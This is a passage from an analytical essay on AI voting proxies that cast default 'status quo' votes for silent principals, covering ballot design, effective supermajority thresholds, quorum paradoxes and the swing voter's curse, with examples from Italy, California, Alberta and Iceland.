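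Many on the left supported the first draft and opposed the second, and many on the right did the reverse. A default of rejecting both would have helped the right on the first vote and the left on the second.

### Several options, linked questions and open seats

Some ballots don't offer a "No" option. In October 2026, Albertans chose between remaining a province of Canada and having their government begin the process for a binding referendum on separation. In unofficial early results reported in NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026), 75.8% chose to remain. A proxy programmed to tick "No" could not have voted on that question, while one that identified the status quo from the law in force would have chosen to remain.

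The same ballot had nine ordinary Yes-or-No questions. AM800 CKLW's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) reports that Alberta's government campaigned for "Yes" on all nine, and that its premier, Danielle Smith, campaigned for remaining in Canada on the tenth. A proxy that treated the government's side as the status quo would have voted for nine changes. On Question 8, about opting out of federal programmes while keeping the funding, "Yes" led in that early count by 175,113 to 173,213. Switching a thousand default votes from "Yes" to "No" would have reversed the lead.

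*Lessons from International Multi-Option Referendum Experiences* covers more than 100 votes with three or more options, so such ballots are not rare. In *Status Quo Bias in Multi-Option Referendum Designs*, Wagenaar distinguishes ballots that include the status quo explicitly, include it implicitly or leave it out. New Zealand left it out in 2015, when voters ranked five designs for a new flag and could not choose the existing one until a second vote the following year. A proxy that picked the design most like the old flag in the first vote would have been making an aesthetic judgement for its principal.

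Where the existing arrangement is one of several options, the proxy can choose it, but knowing which option is the status quo does not help it rank the others. On a ranked ballot, the proxy for a principal who has expressed no preference should therefore rank only the existing arrangement. If that option is eliminated, the default vote no longer counts, and people with views on the alternatives decide between them.

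The status-quo option is harder to identify when ballot questions are linked. California's Proposition 40 of November 2026 would have imposed a one-time tax on billionaires. Opponents put Propositions 41 and 42 on the same ballot, and either could cancel the tax by winning more votes than Proposition 40 (Riquelmy, *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*). If all three failed, the law would stay as it was, so voting "No" on all three looks like the status-quo choice. But if Proposition 40 passed, a "No" on the other two would help bring in the new tax. A "Yes" on either would help block the tax but also help write other new rules into law. James Adams, a political scientist at UC Davis, told Riquelmy that he wasn't sure how to vote.

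An election for office has a status-quo option only if the office-holder is standing. Proposition 5, on the same Californian ballot, would separate the decision to recall an official from the choice of a successor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026). Leaving the official in place is the status-quo option in the recall vote, but the vote on a successor has no such option because the official has already been removed.

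When the incumbent is not running, a designer could treat the candidate from the incumbent's party as the status quo. In California's 2026 race for governor, Gavin Newsom was not running, so this rule would have sent default votes to Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat with his own programme. Even an incumbent can be new to the voters. Under Missouri's redrawn map, about 59% of the voters in incumbent Emanuel Cleaver's district had not lived in it before, and most of them had never had him as their representative.

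### A procedure for the proxy

The argument that caution favours the status quo works only when one option keeps things as they are and rejecting the proposal would lead to that outcome. A proxy can check whether both conditions hold before it casts a default vote.

1. Read the measure's legal text and the official explanation, and record what each option would bring about. Ignore campaign material, and draw no conclusion from words such as "keep", "continue" or "reform".
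2. Describe the arrangement that people live under now, and check again shortly before voting closes in case a court or an official has changed it.
3. Find the reversion point, including any expiry date or statutory fallback. If its practical consequences are seriously in doubt, stop.
4. Look for other questions on the ballot that could change the effect of this one. If the right label depends on their results, stop.
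5. Label an option the status quo only if it both keeps the present arrangement and leads to the reversion point. In an election for office, use the label only if the office-holder is standing and the principal has agreed that the default may cover candidates.
6. If no option qualifies, report that the ballot has no status-quo option, ask the principal, and abstain if no answer comes.

This procedure labels as the status quo "No" in an Italian repeal vote, "Overturn the law" in California while the statute is suspended, "Reject" in both Chilean votes, and "Yes" in the invented town. It does not label any option in the Greek referendum, the Californian wealth-tax measures, New Zealand's first flag vote or the school budget. It also does not label one for Proposition 3, because rejecting that measure would not keep today's tax rates.

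A designer who wanted an answer every time could use the reversion point alone. That would give a definite label on Proposition 3 and the school budget, but the proxy would be voting for a tax cut or a spending cut under an instruction to keep things as they are. A principal might accept that after an explanation, but the words "vote for the status quo" in a settings menu would not explain it well enough.

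### Who could exploit the label

Whoever writes the ballot question can most easily influence which option looks like the status quo. The ACE Project's *Location of the referendum in the institutional framework* warns that a government may draft the question while having an interest in the result. Iceland's government first proposed to ask whether the country should "continue" negotiations on joining the EU, according to Arctic Today's *Iceland plans referendum on EU negotiations for August 29*. The talks had been frozen since 2013, although *Iceland government respects EU referendum ‘No’ vote, prime minister says* (Simsek, 2026) notes that Iceland had never formally withdrawn its application.

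The chair of the Icelandic parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee requested the Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the compatibility with international standards of the referendum question* (2026). The final question, as reported in Brussels Signal's *Iceland to hold referendum on reopening EU membership talks* (2026), was whether negotiations should "start again". A proxy that relied on the wording to identify the status quo could have labelled it "Yes" under the first version and "No" under the final one, even though each answer would have had the same effect under both. "No" won by 52.8% to 47.2%, so a modest number of mislabelled default votes could have changed the result.

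Officials can influence which option counts as the status quo through timing, as the long dispute over Missouri's map shows, and legislators can do so by attaching expiry dates. Romer and Rosenthal warned that a review that cuts an agency's budget to zero unless lawmakers renew it may strengthen the agency, because nobody wants a zero budget. If proxies defined the status quo as the reversion point (the outcome if nothing passes), then in a public vote on renewing an expiring programme, the proxy of every principal who gave no instructions would vote to let it expire. A programme's opponents would therefore have reason to make it temporary, and its supporters would have reason to make it permanent.

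The company that supplies the proxies would have the most direct control over which option is labelled the status quo. It would probably label each ballot once and send the result to all its customers, so changing one label would switch every default vote without altering any principal's record. The company could reduce this risk by publishing each label and the reasons for it when officials finalise the ballot, so that both campaigns have time to object before any proxy votes.

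## How the default raises the majority needed for change

Under a status-quo default, supporters of a change must outnumber its opponents and the silent principals combined. A short calculation gives the majority they need among people with known views.

Let *s* be the silent share, meaning default votes as a fraction of all votes counted, and let *x* be the share of expressed votes that favour the change. Expressed votes make up 1 − *s* of the total, so supporters hold *x*(1 − *s*) of it. They win if this exceeds one half, which happens when

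*x* > 1/(2(1 − *s*)).

The fraction on the right is the effective threshold, the share of expressed votes that a change needs once the default votes count. Equivalently, the change needs more than 1/(1 − 2*s*) supporters for every opponent. The table gives both figures for a ballot with 1,000 votes.

| Silent share | Effective threshold | Supporters per opponent (must exceed) | Opponents who can block the change |
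|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1 | 500 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 1.25 | 400 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 1.67 | 300 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 2.5 | 200 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 5 | 100 |
| 50% | Change cannot win | – | 0 |

The threshold rises faster as the share of silent principals grows. Going from no silent principals to 10% adds 5.6 percentage points, while going from 30% to 40% adds 11.9. At 50%, there are as many default votes as expressed votes, so a change fails even if everyone with a known view wants it.

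On the reference ballot, 350 of the 600 expressed votes (58.3%) favour the change, but it needs 83.3%. The default defeats a change whenever the number of silent principals equals or exceeds the supporters' lead over the opponents. The lead here is 100, so 100 silent principals would have been enough to defeat the change, and there are 400.

The effect is smaller if only some voters use proxies. If another thousand residents mark their own ballots, the 400 default votes are 20% of the 2,000 cast, and the threshold falls to 62.5%.

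### A supermajority that nobody announced

Many institutions require more than a simple majority. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) lists two-thirds for Congress to override a presidential veto, three-fifths to close a Senate debate, and three-fifths to three-quarters to raise taxes in nearly a third of American states. A status-quo default produces a three-fifths threshold when 16.7% of votes come from silent principals, two-thirds at 25%, and three-quarters at 33.3%.

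Legislators write those requirements down before anyone votes, but no statute or ballot paper states the threshold the default creates. Officials counting the reference ballot would report a defeat by 650 to 350, as if the proposal were simply unpopular. Only someone with the proxies' records could tell that 400 of the votes were defaults.

The threshold also differs between questions on the same ballot. If 10% of principals are silent on a speed limit and 45% on the charter of a drainage board, the speed limit needs 55.6% of expressed votes and the charter needs 90.9%. The threshold rises with a question's obscurity, and importance affects it only because people tend to have told their proxies more about important subjects. A campaign against the charter would gain as much by keeping a resident from forming an opinion as by persuading her to oppose it.

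The required majority depends on the proxies' settings as much as on the question. For the thousand invented proxies whose confidence ranged from 55% to 95%, a confidence threshold of 0.6 gives an effective threshold of 55.6%, 0.7 gives 62.5%, and 0.8 gives 83.3%. At 0.9, 700 principals are silent, so no change can pass. A software update that alters this setting between two elections could therefore change the required majority substantially.

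The effective threshold can also rise without proxies. Dixon and Holden argue in *Amending the Constitution* (2009) that the United States Constitution has become harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown, even though the required fractions are the same. Chance alone is less likely to produce a lopsided vote in a larger body. That change took two centuries, and people could at least use the written fraction as a starting point.

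### What simple majority rule has in its favour

The best-known formal case for simple majority rule is the mathematician Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). It proved that only simple majority rule meets four conditions when a group chooses between two options. The rule must give a result for every possible set of votes, treat all voters equally, and treat both options equally (which May called neutrality). It must also be positively responsive, meaning that if a vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option must win.

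Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the theorem by assigning 1 to voters who prefer the change, −1 to those who prefer the alternative and 0 to those who are indifferent. Neutrality then requires that reversing every sign reverses the result. If silent principals count as zeros, the reference ballot fails this test, because the change fails under the default both with 350 supporters and 250 opponents and with those numbers swapped. Hansen shows that a two-thirds rule breaks neutrality in the same way but meets the other three conditions.

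The default can also violate May's condition of positive responsiveness, which requires a tied change to win if one opponent becomes indifferent. Suppose the final count is 500 to 500, which is a tie under the rules. If an opponent becomes indifferent, her proxy still votes against the change, so the tie remains. A two-thirds rule that ignores indifferent voters doesn't violate this condition.

Two qualifications limit what the theorem proves here. Officials still count the votes by simple majority rule, so the software breaches neutrality earlier, when it turns opinions into votes. And a zero in May's model stands for someone who is indifferent, while many silent principals do have a preference that their proxies don't know. Under the theorem, though, people who really are indifferent should count for neither side.

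May's theorem also doesn't show that neutrality is worth having. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* defends neutrality by arguing that a rule without it has a ranking of the options built in before anyone votes, such as one that favours the status quo. Someone who thinks the status quo deserves that advantage won't see this as a fault.

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor offered a different argument in 1969. As Goodin and List summarise it, simple majority rule gives every voter the best chance of being on the winning side, provided that any two voters are as likely to disagree as to agree.

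The default lowers those chances in a group of five with two silent members, the same 40% share as on the reference ballot. Each of the other three is equally likely to support or oppose a change. If the silent members' proxies abstain, each of the three gets the result they want three times in four, because they lose only when both of the others disagree with them. Under the default, the change passes only if all three support it. Opponents then always win and supporters win one time in four, so the average chance for the three drops from 75% to 62.5%. The two silent members gain nothing from the default if their preferences are unrelated to those of the other three, because the result matches their preferences half the time under either rule.

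The argument assumes that making an unwanted change does as much harm as missing a wanted one. If an unwanted change did five times as much harm, it would make sense to require five supporters for each opponent. But that requirement would then make sense on every ballot with those stakes, regardless of how many people had not told their proxies what they thought.

### Defences of special majorities

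Most people who favour special majorities want the conservative bias. Goodin and List's clearest example is the criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Libertarians argue similarly for making taxes hard to pass. Both justifications depend on the subject of the decision, and Goodin and List hold that anyone who wants to treat the options differently must justify doing so. A default that covers every ballot question cannot be justified question by question.

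Goodin and List also describe a symmetrical special majority, which avoids the bias. Either option needs the same large majority, and if neither gets it, the vote is undecided. This addresses the political theorist Brian Barry's old complaint that the status quo could not get the required majority either. On the reference ballot, the status quo has 41.7% of expressed votes. Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have at most two of three features: equal treatment of the options, a veto for minorities, and a decision whenever one side has more votes. The status-quo default lacks the first. A symmetrical special majority lacks the third, so if neither option gets the majority, some other procedure must decide, such as leaving the matter to lower levels of government.

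People usually defend vetoes as a way to protect minorities, since a majority may otherwise override a small group with distinctive interests. The default does create a veto on the reference ballot, where 100 opponents out of 600 people with known views can stop the change. But any 100 opponents have that veto, whether or not they are vulnerable, and with 10% silent, the same 100 could not stop the change. The default also works against a minority that suffers under an existing law, because that minority needs a change. Goodin and List prove that any rule that always reaches a decision and lets a minority block change must require a supermajority to overturn the status quo, which here means 501 of the 600.

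The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, who has written a history of supermajority rules, objects that such rules fail to give each person's judgement equal weight. Her criticism applies more strongly to the default than to an enacted rule. When the silent share is 40%, one opponent offsets five supporters, and nobody decided that opponents' judgements deserved that much weight. Schwartzberg also argues that constitutions can get stability by other means, such as delays and repeated majority votes, which slow change without letting a minority block it permanently.

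A special majority might instead serve as a higher standard of proof. Goodin and List model a vote in which one answer is correct, both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each voter independently has a probability *p*, above one half, of choosing correctly. To be more than *c* certain that the majority is right, its lead must be greater than

log(1/*c* − 1) / log(1/*p* − 1).

If voters are right 60% of the time, a lead of 8 votes gives 95% certainty that the majority is right. If they are right only 51% of the time, the lead must be 74. Neither figure depends on how many people voted or stayed silent. The supporters' lead on the reference ballot is 100, yet the default requires more than 400. Real voters share news sources and copy one another, so 100 votes are weaker evidence than in the model. Widespread silence might also mean that even the people who voted know little about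 the question, but that would be a reason to trust both sides less, not to add 400 votes to one of them.

When voters choose among several policies, majority preferences can form a cycle, with B preferred to A, C to B and A to C. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that requiring a 64% majority prevents such cycles if voters' views are similar enough, which roughly means that opinions cluster and don't split into hostile camps. The figure comes from a geometric bound. If policies differ on *k* issues, the share of voters who prefer any given rival to the average voter's ideal policy is at most 1 − (*k*/(*k* + 1))^*k*. This limit is one half for a single issue and five-ninths for two, and it never exceeds about 63.2%.

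A status-quo default raises the majority needed for change to 64% of the other votes when just under 22% of votes come from silent principals. This doesn't help on a yes-or-no question, because two options cannot form a circle. In a series of votes on several policies, the default would prevent circles on some questions and not others, depending on how many principals were silent. By contrast, *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) reports that the procedure for electing the doge, which dates from 1268, used a supermajority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula, and that the electors knew what majority they needed.

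The argument that irreversible decisions justify a higher threshold fits some ballots well. Moldovanu and Rosar, in *Brexit*, model an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, when leaving is final and remaining is not. They find that a supermajority requirement does better than a simple majority. Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that binding referendums on constitutional questions need supermajorities to achieve the equality that majority rule promises. Both arguments support a high threshold for momentous questions, but the default probably raises the threshold more for minor ones. After months of debate about leaving a union, most people have a view their proxies can find. Fewer would have a view on an obscure, easily reversed change to a drainage charter, so that change would face the higher threshold.

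In a model by Compte and Jehiel, a committee considers one proposal after another. It wastes time if it demands too much agreement and adopts poor proposals if it demands too little. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member gains more than the average from a proposal. If projects typically give 80% of members a little more than the average and leave the other 20% far below it, the committee should require 80% approval. The threshold can therefore vary from one kind of decision to another, but it doesn't vary with the number of people whose records are incomplete, because that number doesn't measure who gains and who loses.

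A principal who understands the status-quo default and chooses it has consented to how her own vote is cast. But the majority needed for change also depends on other principals' silence, and she cannot consent on their behalf. In their work on self-stable constitutions, Barbera and Jackson suggest a suitable test, which is whether voters would keep a voting rule if they voted on it. That vote would have to be held without the default, because otherwise the proxies of silent principals would vote to keep it.

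### Voting theory that starts from the status quo

Some voting theorists give the status quo a special place for reasons more specific than a general preference for caution. Richelson (1984), in *Social choice and the status quo*, wanted to ensure that an election doesn't leave a majority worse off. His Not Worse-Off Principle forbids choosing an option that would lose to the status quo in a straight majority vote. He also asked for (*m* − 1) neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat all options except the status quo alike.

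Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, repeat an example of Richelson's with nine voters, three proposals and the status quo. Four voters put proposal C first, three put A first and two put B first, while everyone puts the status quo second. If the proposal with the most first choices wins, C is adopted even though the other five voters prefer the status quo to C. No proposal beats the status quo in a head-to-head vote, so under Richelson's principle the status quo should stay.

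Shapiro and Talmon build a general theory on this idea. They call the status quo "Reality" and argue that it belongs on every ballot, because whoever sets the options could otherwise veto it. If a government offers three new sites for a hospital, voters should also be able to vote to keep the hospital where it is. On this view, New Zealand's first flag vote, which left out the existing flag, was badly designed.

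A proposal is "Reality-viable" if more voters prefer it to the status quo than the other way round. Shapiro and Talmon would choose only among viable proposals and keep the status quo if there are none. If one viable proposal beats all the others in pairwise votes, it wins. If none does, because majority preferences form a cycle, their most conservative rule keeps the status quo. They acknowledge that this rule can keep an arrangement that every voter ranks last. More permissive versions choose one of the viable proposals, such as the one with the largest lead over the status quo.

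None of this supports a status-quo default. Richelson, Shapiro and Talmon compare each proposal with the status quo by counting the people who prefer one to the other, and a proposal needs only a simple majority in that comparison. On the reference ballot the change is viable by 350 to 250. Guaranteeing the status quo a place among the options ensures that voters can choose it, but the default also counts people who have expressed no such preference as choosing it. The starting point matters even without those extra votes, since Richelson found that when a group applies his procedure repeatedly, the results depend heavily on where it began.

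### Virtual votes against fake voters

One branch of this work does add votes for the status quo, to guard against sybils. These are fake or duplicate voters, and they are a serious problem for any online election. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon proposed requiring a supermajority for change so that sybils could not force a change through. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, extended the method to elections in which some genuine voters do not vote.

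The "Reality-Enforcing" rule adds *τ* virtual votes for the status quo for every vote cast, so a change needs more than (1 + *τ*)/2 of the votes cast. A status-quo default adds *s*/(1 − *s*) votes for every expressed vote. Substituting this for *τ* gives 1/(2(1 − *s*)), the effective threshold found earlier. On the reference ballot, the equivalent *τ* is two-thirds. The two rules use the same arithmetic, but the designer of a Reality-Enforcing election chooses *τ* in advance, and the rule doesn't attribute the virtual votes to any voter.

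Meir and colleagues judge such a rule by safety and liveness. In its strict form, safety means that a change never passes unless most genuine voters support it, including those who stayed away. Liveness means that genuine voters who take part can pass a change if they all want it, even if every fake account votes against it. Let *σ* be the share of fakes in the whole electorate and *μ* the share of genuine voters who don't vote. The conditions are:

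- for safety, *τ* ≥ (*σ* + *μ*)/(1 − *μ*)
- for liveness, *τ* < (1 − 2*σ* − *μ*)/(1 − *μ*)

Both can hold only if 3*σ* + 2*μ* is less than 1. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better if it uses only the votes, without knowing which are fake. With full turnout, fakes must make up less than one-third. The paper gives 20% fakes with 20% absentees as a workable case, but 3*σ* + 2*μ* then equals exactly 1, which its theorem rules out.

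An electorate of 1,000 with 100 fakes and 300 absentees is within the limit. Safety requires at least 400 virtual votes, and liveness requires fewer than 500. If the absentees were silent principals with a status-quo default, their proxies would supply only 300, too few for safety. The default therefore does not protect against fake accounts, whose operators would instruct them to vote for the change.

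Without fakes, the safety condition becomes *τ* ≥ *μ*/(1 − *μ*). If the absentees are silent principals, this is exactly the number of votes that a status-quo default adds. This is the strongest formal argument for the rule, because any change that passes under the default has the support of most principals, even if every silent one opposes it. Fewer default votes would not guarantee this.

The next table applies the formulas to a ballot like the reference ballot, with 600 expressed votes and 400 silent principals. It varies how many of the silent principals' proxies vote for the status quo while the rest abstain. The last column gives the largest share of all principals who could oppose a change that still passes.

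| Default votes | Effective threshold | Possible opposition to a change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | just under 70% |
| 100 | 58.3% | just under 65% |
| 200 | 66.7% | just under 60% |
| 300 | 75% | just under 55% |
| 400 | 83.3% | just under 50% |

Each additional hundred default votes raises the threshold by 8.3 points and lowers the worst case by five. At low turnout, a completely safe default makes change impossible. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If the other 92.5% were silent principals in a yes-or-no vote, a completely safe default would defeat every proposal.

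The worst case in the last column requires all 400 silent principals to oppose the change. Meir and colleagues also consider elections in which those who vote are a random sample of genuine voters, so absentees hold much the same views. The safety condition then falls to *τ* ≥ *σ*/(1 − *μ*), and if there are no fakes, a large electorate needs no virtual votes. On the reference ballot, silent principals who resembled the rest would split about 233 to 167 in favour, so the default would defeat a change that 583 of the 1,000 people supported.

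## How voting for the status quo differs from abstaining

A default vote can harm a proposal more than an abstention does, depending on how officials count the ballot. Under a simple majority of votes cast, an abstention adds nothing to either side, while a default vote adds one vote to the status quo. *Referendums in Europe* distinguishes two other rules that also take non-voters into account. A participation quorum makes a vote valid only if a set share of registered voters take part. An approval quorum makes the vote's validity depend on the share of the whole electorate that supports the change.

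The table applies four rules to the reference ballot, assuming that its 1,000 principals are the whole electorate. The two quorum rules also require more votes for the change than against it.

| Counting rule | What a default vote adds | If silent proxies abstain | If they vote for the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | One vote against | Passes, 350–250 | Fails, 350–650 |
| Majority of everyone entitled to vote | Nothing that matters | Fails, 350 of the 501 needed | Fails, 350 of the 501 needed |
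| Approval quorum of 30% | One vote against | Passes, 350–250 | Fails, 350–650 |
| Participation quorum of 50% | One vote against and one towards turnout | Passes, 350–250 | Fails, 350–650 |

When a change needs votes from more than half of all eligible voters, abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) gives two examples from Germany's Weimar Republic. A proposal to confiscate royal property won 93.3% of the votes in 1926, and one to repudiate German war guilt won 94.5% in 1929. Both failed because the constitution also required a majority of eligible voters. Under such a rule, a designer's choice between having a proxy abstain and having it vote for the status quo affects only the published tally.

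Voting for the status quo still differs from abstaining when the approval quorum is below half the electorate. If the quorum is 30%, for example, default votes for the status quo don't affect whether supporters reach it, but they can still outnumber the supporters' votes and defeat the proposal.

### When a vote against helps the change

Under a participation quorum, a default vote can help a change pass. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to vote and at least half must take part. 300 vote for a change, 150 vote against it, and 550 are silent. If all 550 stay away, turnout is 45% and the result is void. The next table shows what happens as more of them use proxies that follow the status-quo default.

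| Default votes | For–against | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300–150 | 45% | Void |
| 50 | 300–200 | 50% | Change passes |
| 100 | 300–250 | 55% | Change passes |
| 150 | 300–300 | 60% | Change fails on a tie |
| 550 | 300–700 | 100% | Change fails |

With 100 default votes, the proxies bring about the change they voted against. More generally, let *Y* be the number of expressed votes for the change, *N* the number against, and *Q* the turnout required for a quorum. The change passes if the number of default votes is at least *Q* − *Y* − *N* but less than *Y* − *N*. This is possible only if *Y* is more than half of *Q*, so with a 50% quorum, supporters must make up more than a quarter of the electorate.

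A person who opposes a change may do better by not voting. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* calls this problem the no-show paradox, after work by Fishburn and Brams in 1983. A designer who wanted proxies to preserve the status quo would therefore have to make them forecast turnout and sometimes abstain. Even a void result may not preserve the status quo. After an invalid local referendum in the Netherlands, the city council votes on the question and could approve or reject the change.

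If everyone had a proxy with a status-quo default, turnout would always be 100%, so any participation quorum would be met even if nobody cared about the question.

### Italy, April 1999

The Italian referendum of 1999 failed in almost this way, although 91.5% of valid votes backed abolishing the proportional system that filled a quarter of the seats in the lower house. Most parties in the governing coalition and many in the opposition supported the change, according to Deseret News' *Poor voter turnout halts Italian reform bid* (1999). Supporters celebrated for a few hours on the night of the count before the final figures put turnout below half, as Ciarnelli (1999) reported in *Referendum senza quorum, Viminale in tilt*.

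*Referendum popolari*, the official results from the Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali in Italy's interior ministry, lists 24,447,521 voters out of 49,309,060 electors, or 49.58%. Turnout was 207,010 short of the required majority of electors. The change received 21,161,866 votes in favor and 1,960,022 against.

If proxies had cast 207,010 more votes against the reform, it would have passed by about 21.2 million to 2.2 million. They would have needed about 19.2 million to defeat it. With everything else unchanged, the reform would have passed if from 1% to 77% of the people who stayed at home had used proxies with a status-quo default, but it would have failed if all of them had.

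Many of those people had stayed away on purpose. Ciarnelli reported record abstention among voters of the Northern League and Communist Refoundation, and the prime minister, Massimo D'Alema, criticised opponents who had urged people not to vote. If a boycotter's proxy had found no recorded view and voted against the reform, it would have undermined the boycott. In a country with a participation quorum, principals therefore need to be able to tell their proxies to stay away, and the proxies must not treat that instruction as the absence of a recorded view.

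A voter can also take part without choosing a side. More than 1.3 million of the people counted in the turnout figure cast blank or otherwise invalid ballots. Such a ballot helps a change reach the quorum without adding a vote against it. In the example with 300 supporters and 150 opponents, 100 blank ballots would let the change pass by 300 to 150. A menu option labelled "abstain" should therefore specify whether the proxy submits a blank ballot or no ballot.

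A month after the vote, twelve senators proposed abolishing the quorum. In their bill, *Abolizione del quorum di partecipazione al referendum previsto dal quarto comma dell'articolo 75* (Basini, Bornacin and colleagues, 1999), they argued that Italians who stayed at home counted for more than those who voted. They calculated that if turnout had been 70% and every additional voter had opposed the reform, the reform would still have won more than 60% of valid votes.

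Italy kept the quorum. A second referendum on the same question in May 2000 drew 32.4% of voters. From 1997 to 2016, Italians voted eight times on repealing laws, and only the 2011 vote reached the quorum. Turnout on five justice questions in 2022 was 20.8%, according to ANSA (2022). In 2025, it was 30.6% on citizenship and job protections, after the governing coalition had openly supported abstention, as AP News reported in *Italy's referendum on citizenship and job protections fails because of low turnout* (2025).

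### How quorums change turnout

Italy's experience fits a wider pattern. In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that now belong to the European Union, and found that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. They attribute this to opponents of a change who expect to lose and stay away in the hope of making the vote void.

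In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, the incentive comes from the campaigns. One party supports reform and another the status quo, and each spends money to get its supporters to vote. In a numerical example without a quorum, the two parties spend equally, half the electorate votes on average, and reform has a 50% chance of winning. With a quorum of 25%, the status-quo party stops spending and relies on low turnout. Expected turnout falls to 31%, but the reform party's extra spending raises the chance of reform to 59%. With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is 35% and the chance of reform is 43%.

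Herrera and Mattozzi call the last case the quorum paradox. Expected turnout would have exceeded 40% without the requirement. To avoid the paradox, they recommend a quorum of less than half the turnout officials want, which in this example means 12% for a target of 40%. The case with a 25% quorum also shows that quorums don't always favour the status quo. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) reached the same conclusion in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, using a model in which voters consider the chance that their vote will decide the result.

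Evidence from Oregon suggests how often default votes might help a change pass. From 1997, the state required 50% turnout for local property-tax measures. Herrera and Mattozzi cite Foley's count of 1,117 measures, 141 of which failed only because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted against them to reach the required turnout. Proxies with a status-quo default would not necessarily have led to all of these passing, since too many default votes would have defeated them.

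An approval quorum avoids this reversal, because a vote against a change can never help it reach the required level of support. Herrera and Mattozzi argue that their analysis applies to both participation and approval quorums, but the results can differ in Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães's second model, as *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* notes. In a later laboratory experiment, *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019), either an approval quorum or a rejection quorum performed best, depending on the criterion, and a participation quorum didn't come first on any.

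### The swing voter's curse

The main argument for abstaining under simple majority rule is that a voter who knows little about a question can do better by abstaining than by voting for the option that seems more likely to be right. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that this is true even when voting takes no effort or money.

Suppose three neighbours vote on replacing a shared boiler, and a tie keeps the old one. All three want a new boiler if the price is low and the old one if it is high. Only one has seen the quotation. The other two think there is a 90% chance that the price is high.

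If those two vote to keep the boiler, it stays whatever the price, which is a mistake 10% of the time. If they abstain, the neighbour who has seen the quotation always makes the right choice. Even one uninformed vote for the old boiler is enough to do harm, because when the price is low it creates a tie, and a tie keeps the old boiler. The extra vote changes nothing when the price is high, since the informed neighbour also votes to keep the boiler.

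Feddersen and Pesendorfer's opening example is quite close to a status-quo default because it has the same 90% belief in favour of the status quo. A vote matters only when it changes the result, and in this case a vote for the status quo does so only when the status quo is the wrong choice. The default can therefore be right on nine ballots out of ten and still be worse than abstaining on all of them.

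"The Swing Voter's Curse" tries to explain why people who are already in the voting booth leave questions blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution, although it came first on the ballot. A status-quo default would turn blanks like these into votes against the amendment.

In the laboratory, people partly follow this reasoning. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) found that turnout and margins of victory came close to the theory's predictions, although individuals varied. But *The Case for Nil Votes*, by Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, reports an experiment in which 55% of uninformed participants voted for a candidate when voting was voluntary, and the rest abstained. The researchers attribute much of this voting to a sense of civic duty, and estimate that 45%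 of participants disliked doing anything other than choosing a candidate. A proxy has no sense of civic duty, but its principal might prefer it to vote for that reason.

### Where the argument fails for proxies

The argument assumes that voters would agree if they all knew the facts. The three neighbours disagree only because two of them don't know the price. But voters' interests conflict on many ballots, as when landlords and tenants vote on rent control, and an informed landlord's vote doesn't show what a tenant should want. Kim and Fey (2005) analysed elections in which the same facts lead voters to opposite preferences. They found that the option a minority prefers can be almost certain to win, leaving up to two-thirds of the electorate dissatisfied.

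It also assumes that somebody is informed. If none of the neighbours had seen the quotation, keeping the old boiler would be right 90% of the time, and a vote based on that belief would be better than leaving the result to chance.

Not every uninformed voter should abstain when some voters are committed, meaning that they vote the same way whatever the facts are. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, if one side has more committed voters, some uninformed voters should vote for the other side to cancel the difference, and the rest should abstain. On the reference ballot, suppose that 330 supporters and all 250 opponents are committed, while the other 20 supporters have studied the evidence. If 80 silent principals voted against the change, the committed votes would balance at 330 each, and the 20 informed voters would decide. The other 320 silent principals should abstain. The model therefore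 justifies 80 votes for the status quo, while a full default would cast 400. If opponents had more committed voters than supporters, the balancing votes should go to the change instead.

A further problem is that a proxy labels its principal silent because it has too little information about the principal, whereas the voter in the model knows too little about the question. A hydraulic engineer who has never mentioned flood defences to her proxy counts as silent on a new flood wall, although she may understand the plan better than anyone else in town. Her neighbour, who misread a leaflet and complains about the wall every week, has an expressed view. If her proxy abstains, it leaves the decision to voters like him. The swing voter's curse therefore supports abstention only to the extent that silent principals know less than those who have expressed a view.

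Voters may also want to influence policy without changing who wins. *Voting as communicating mandates* considers elections in which every vote shifts the winner's policy slightly. The usual reasoning about a deciding vote doesn't apply there, because an uninformed vote has some effect however others vote.

### What abstention costs

Abstention leaves the decision to people who have expressed views. On the reference ballot, 350 supporters, or 35% of the electorate, can pass the change for everyone. Turnout is already far lower in referendums than in elections for office, according to *Why is participation low in referendums?*, so proxies that often abstain would leave participation low.

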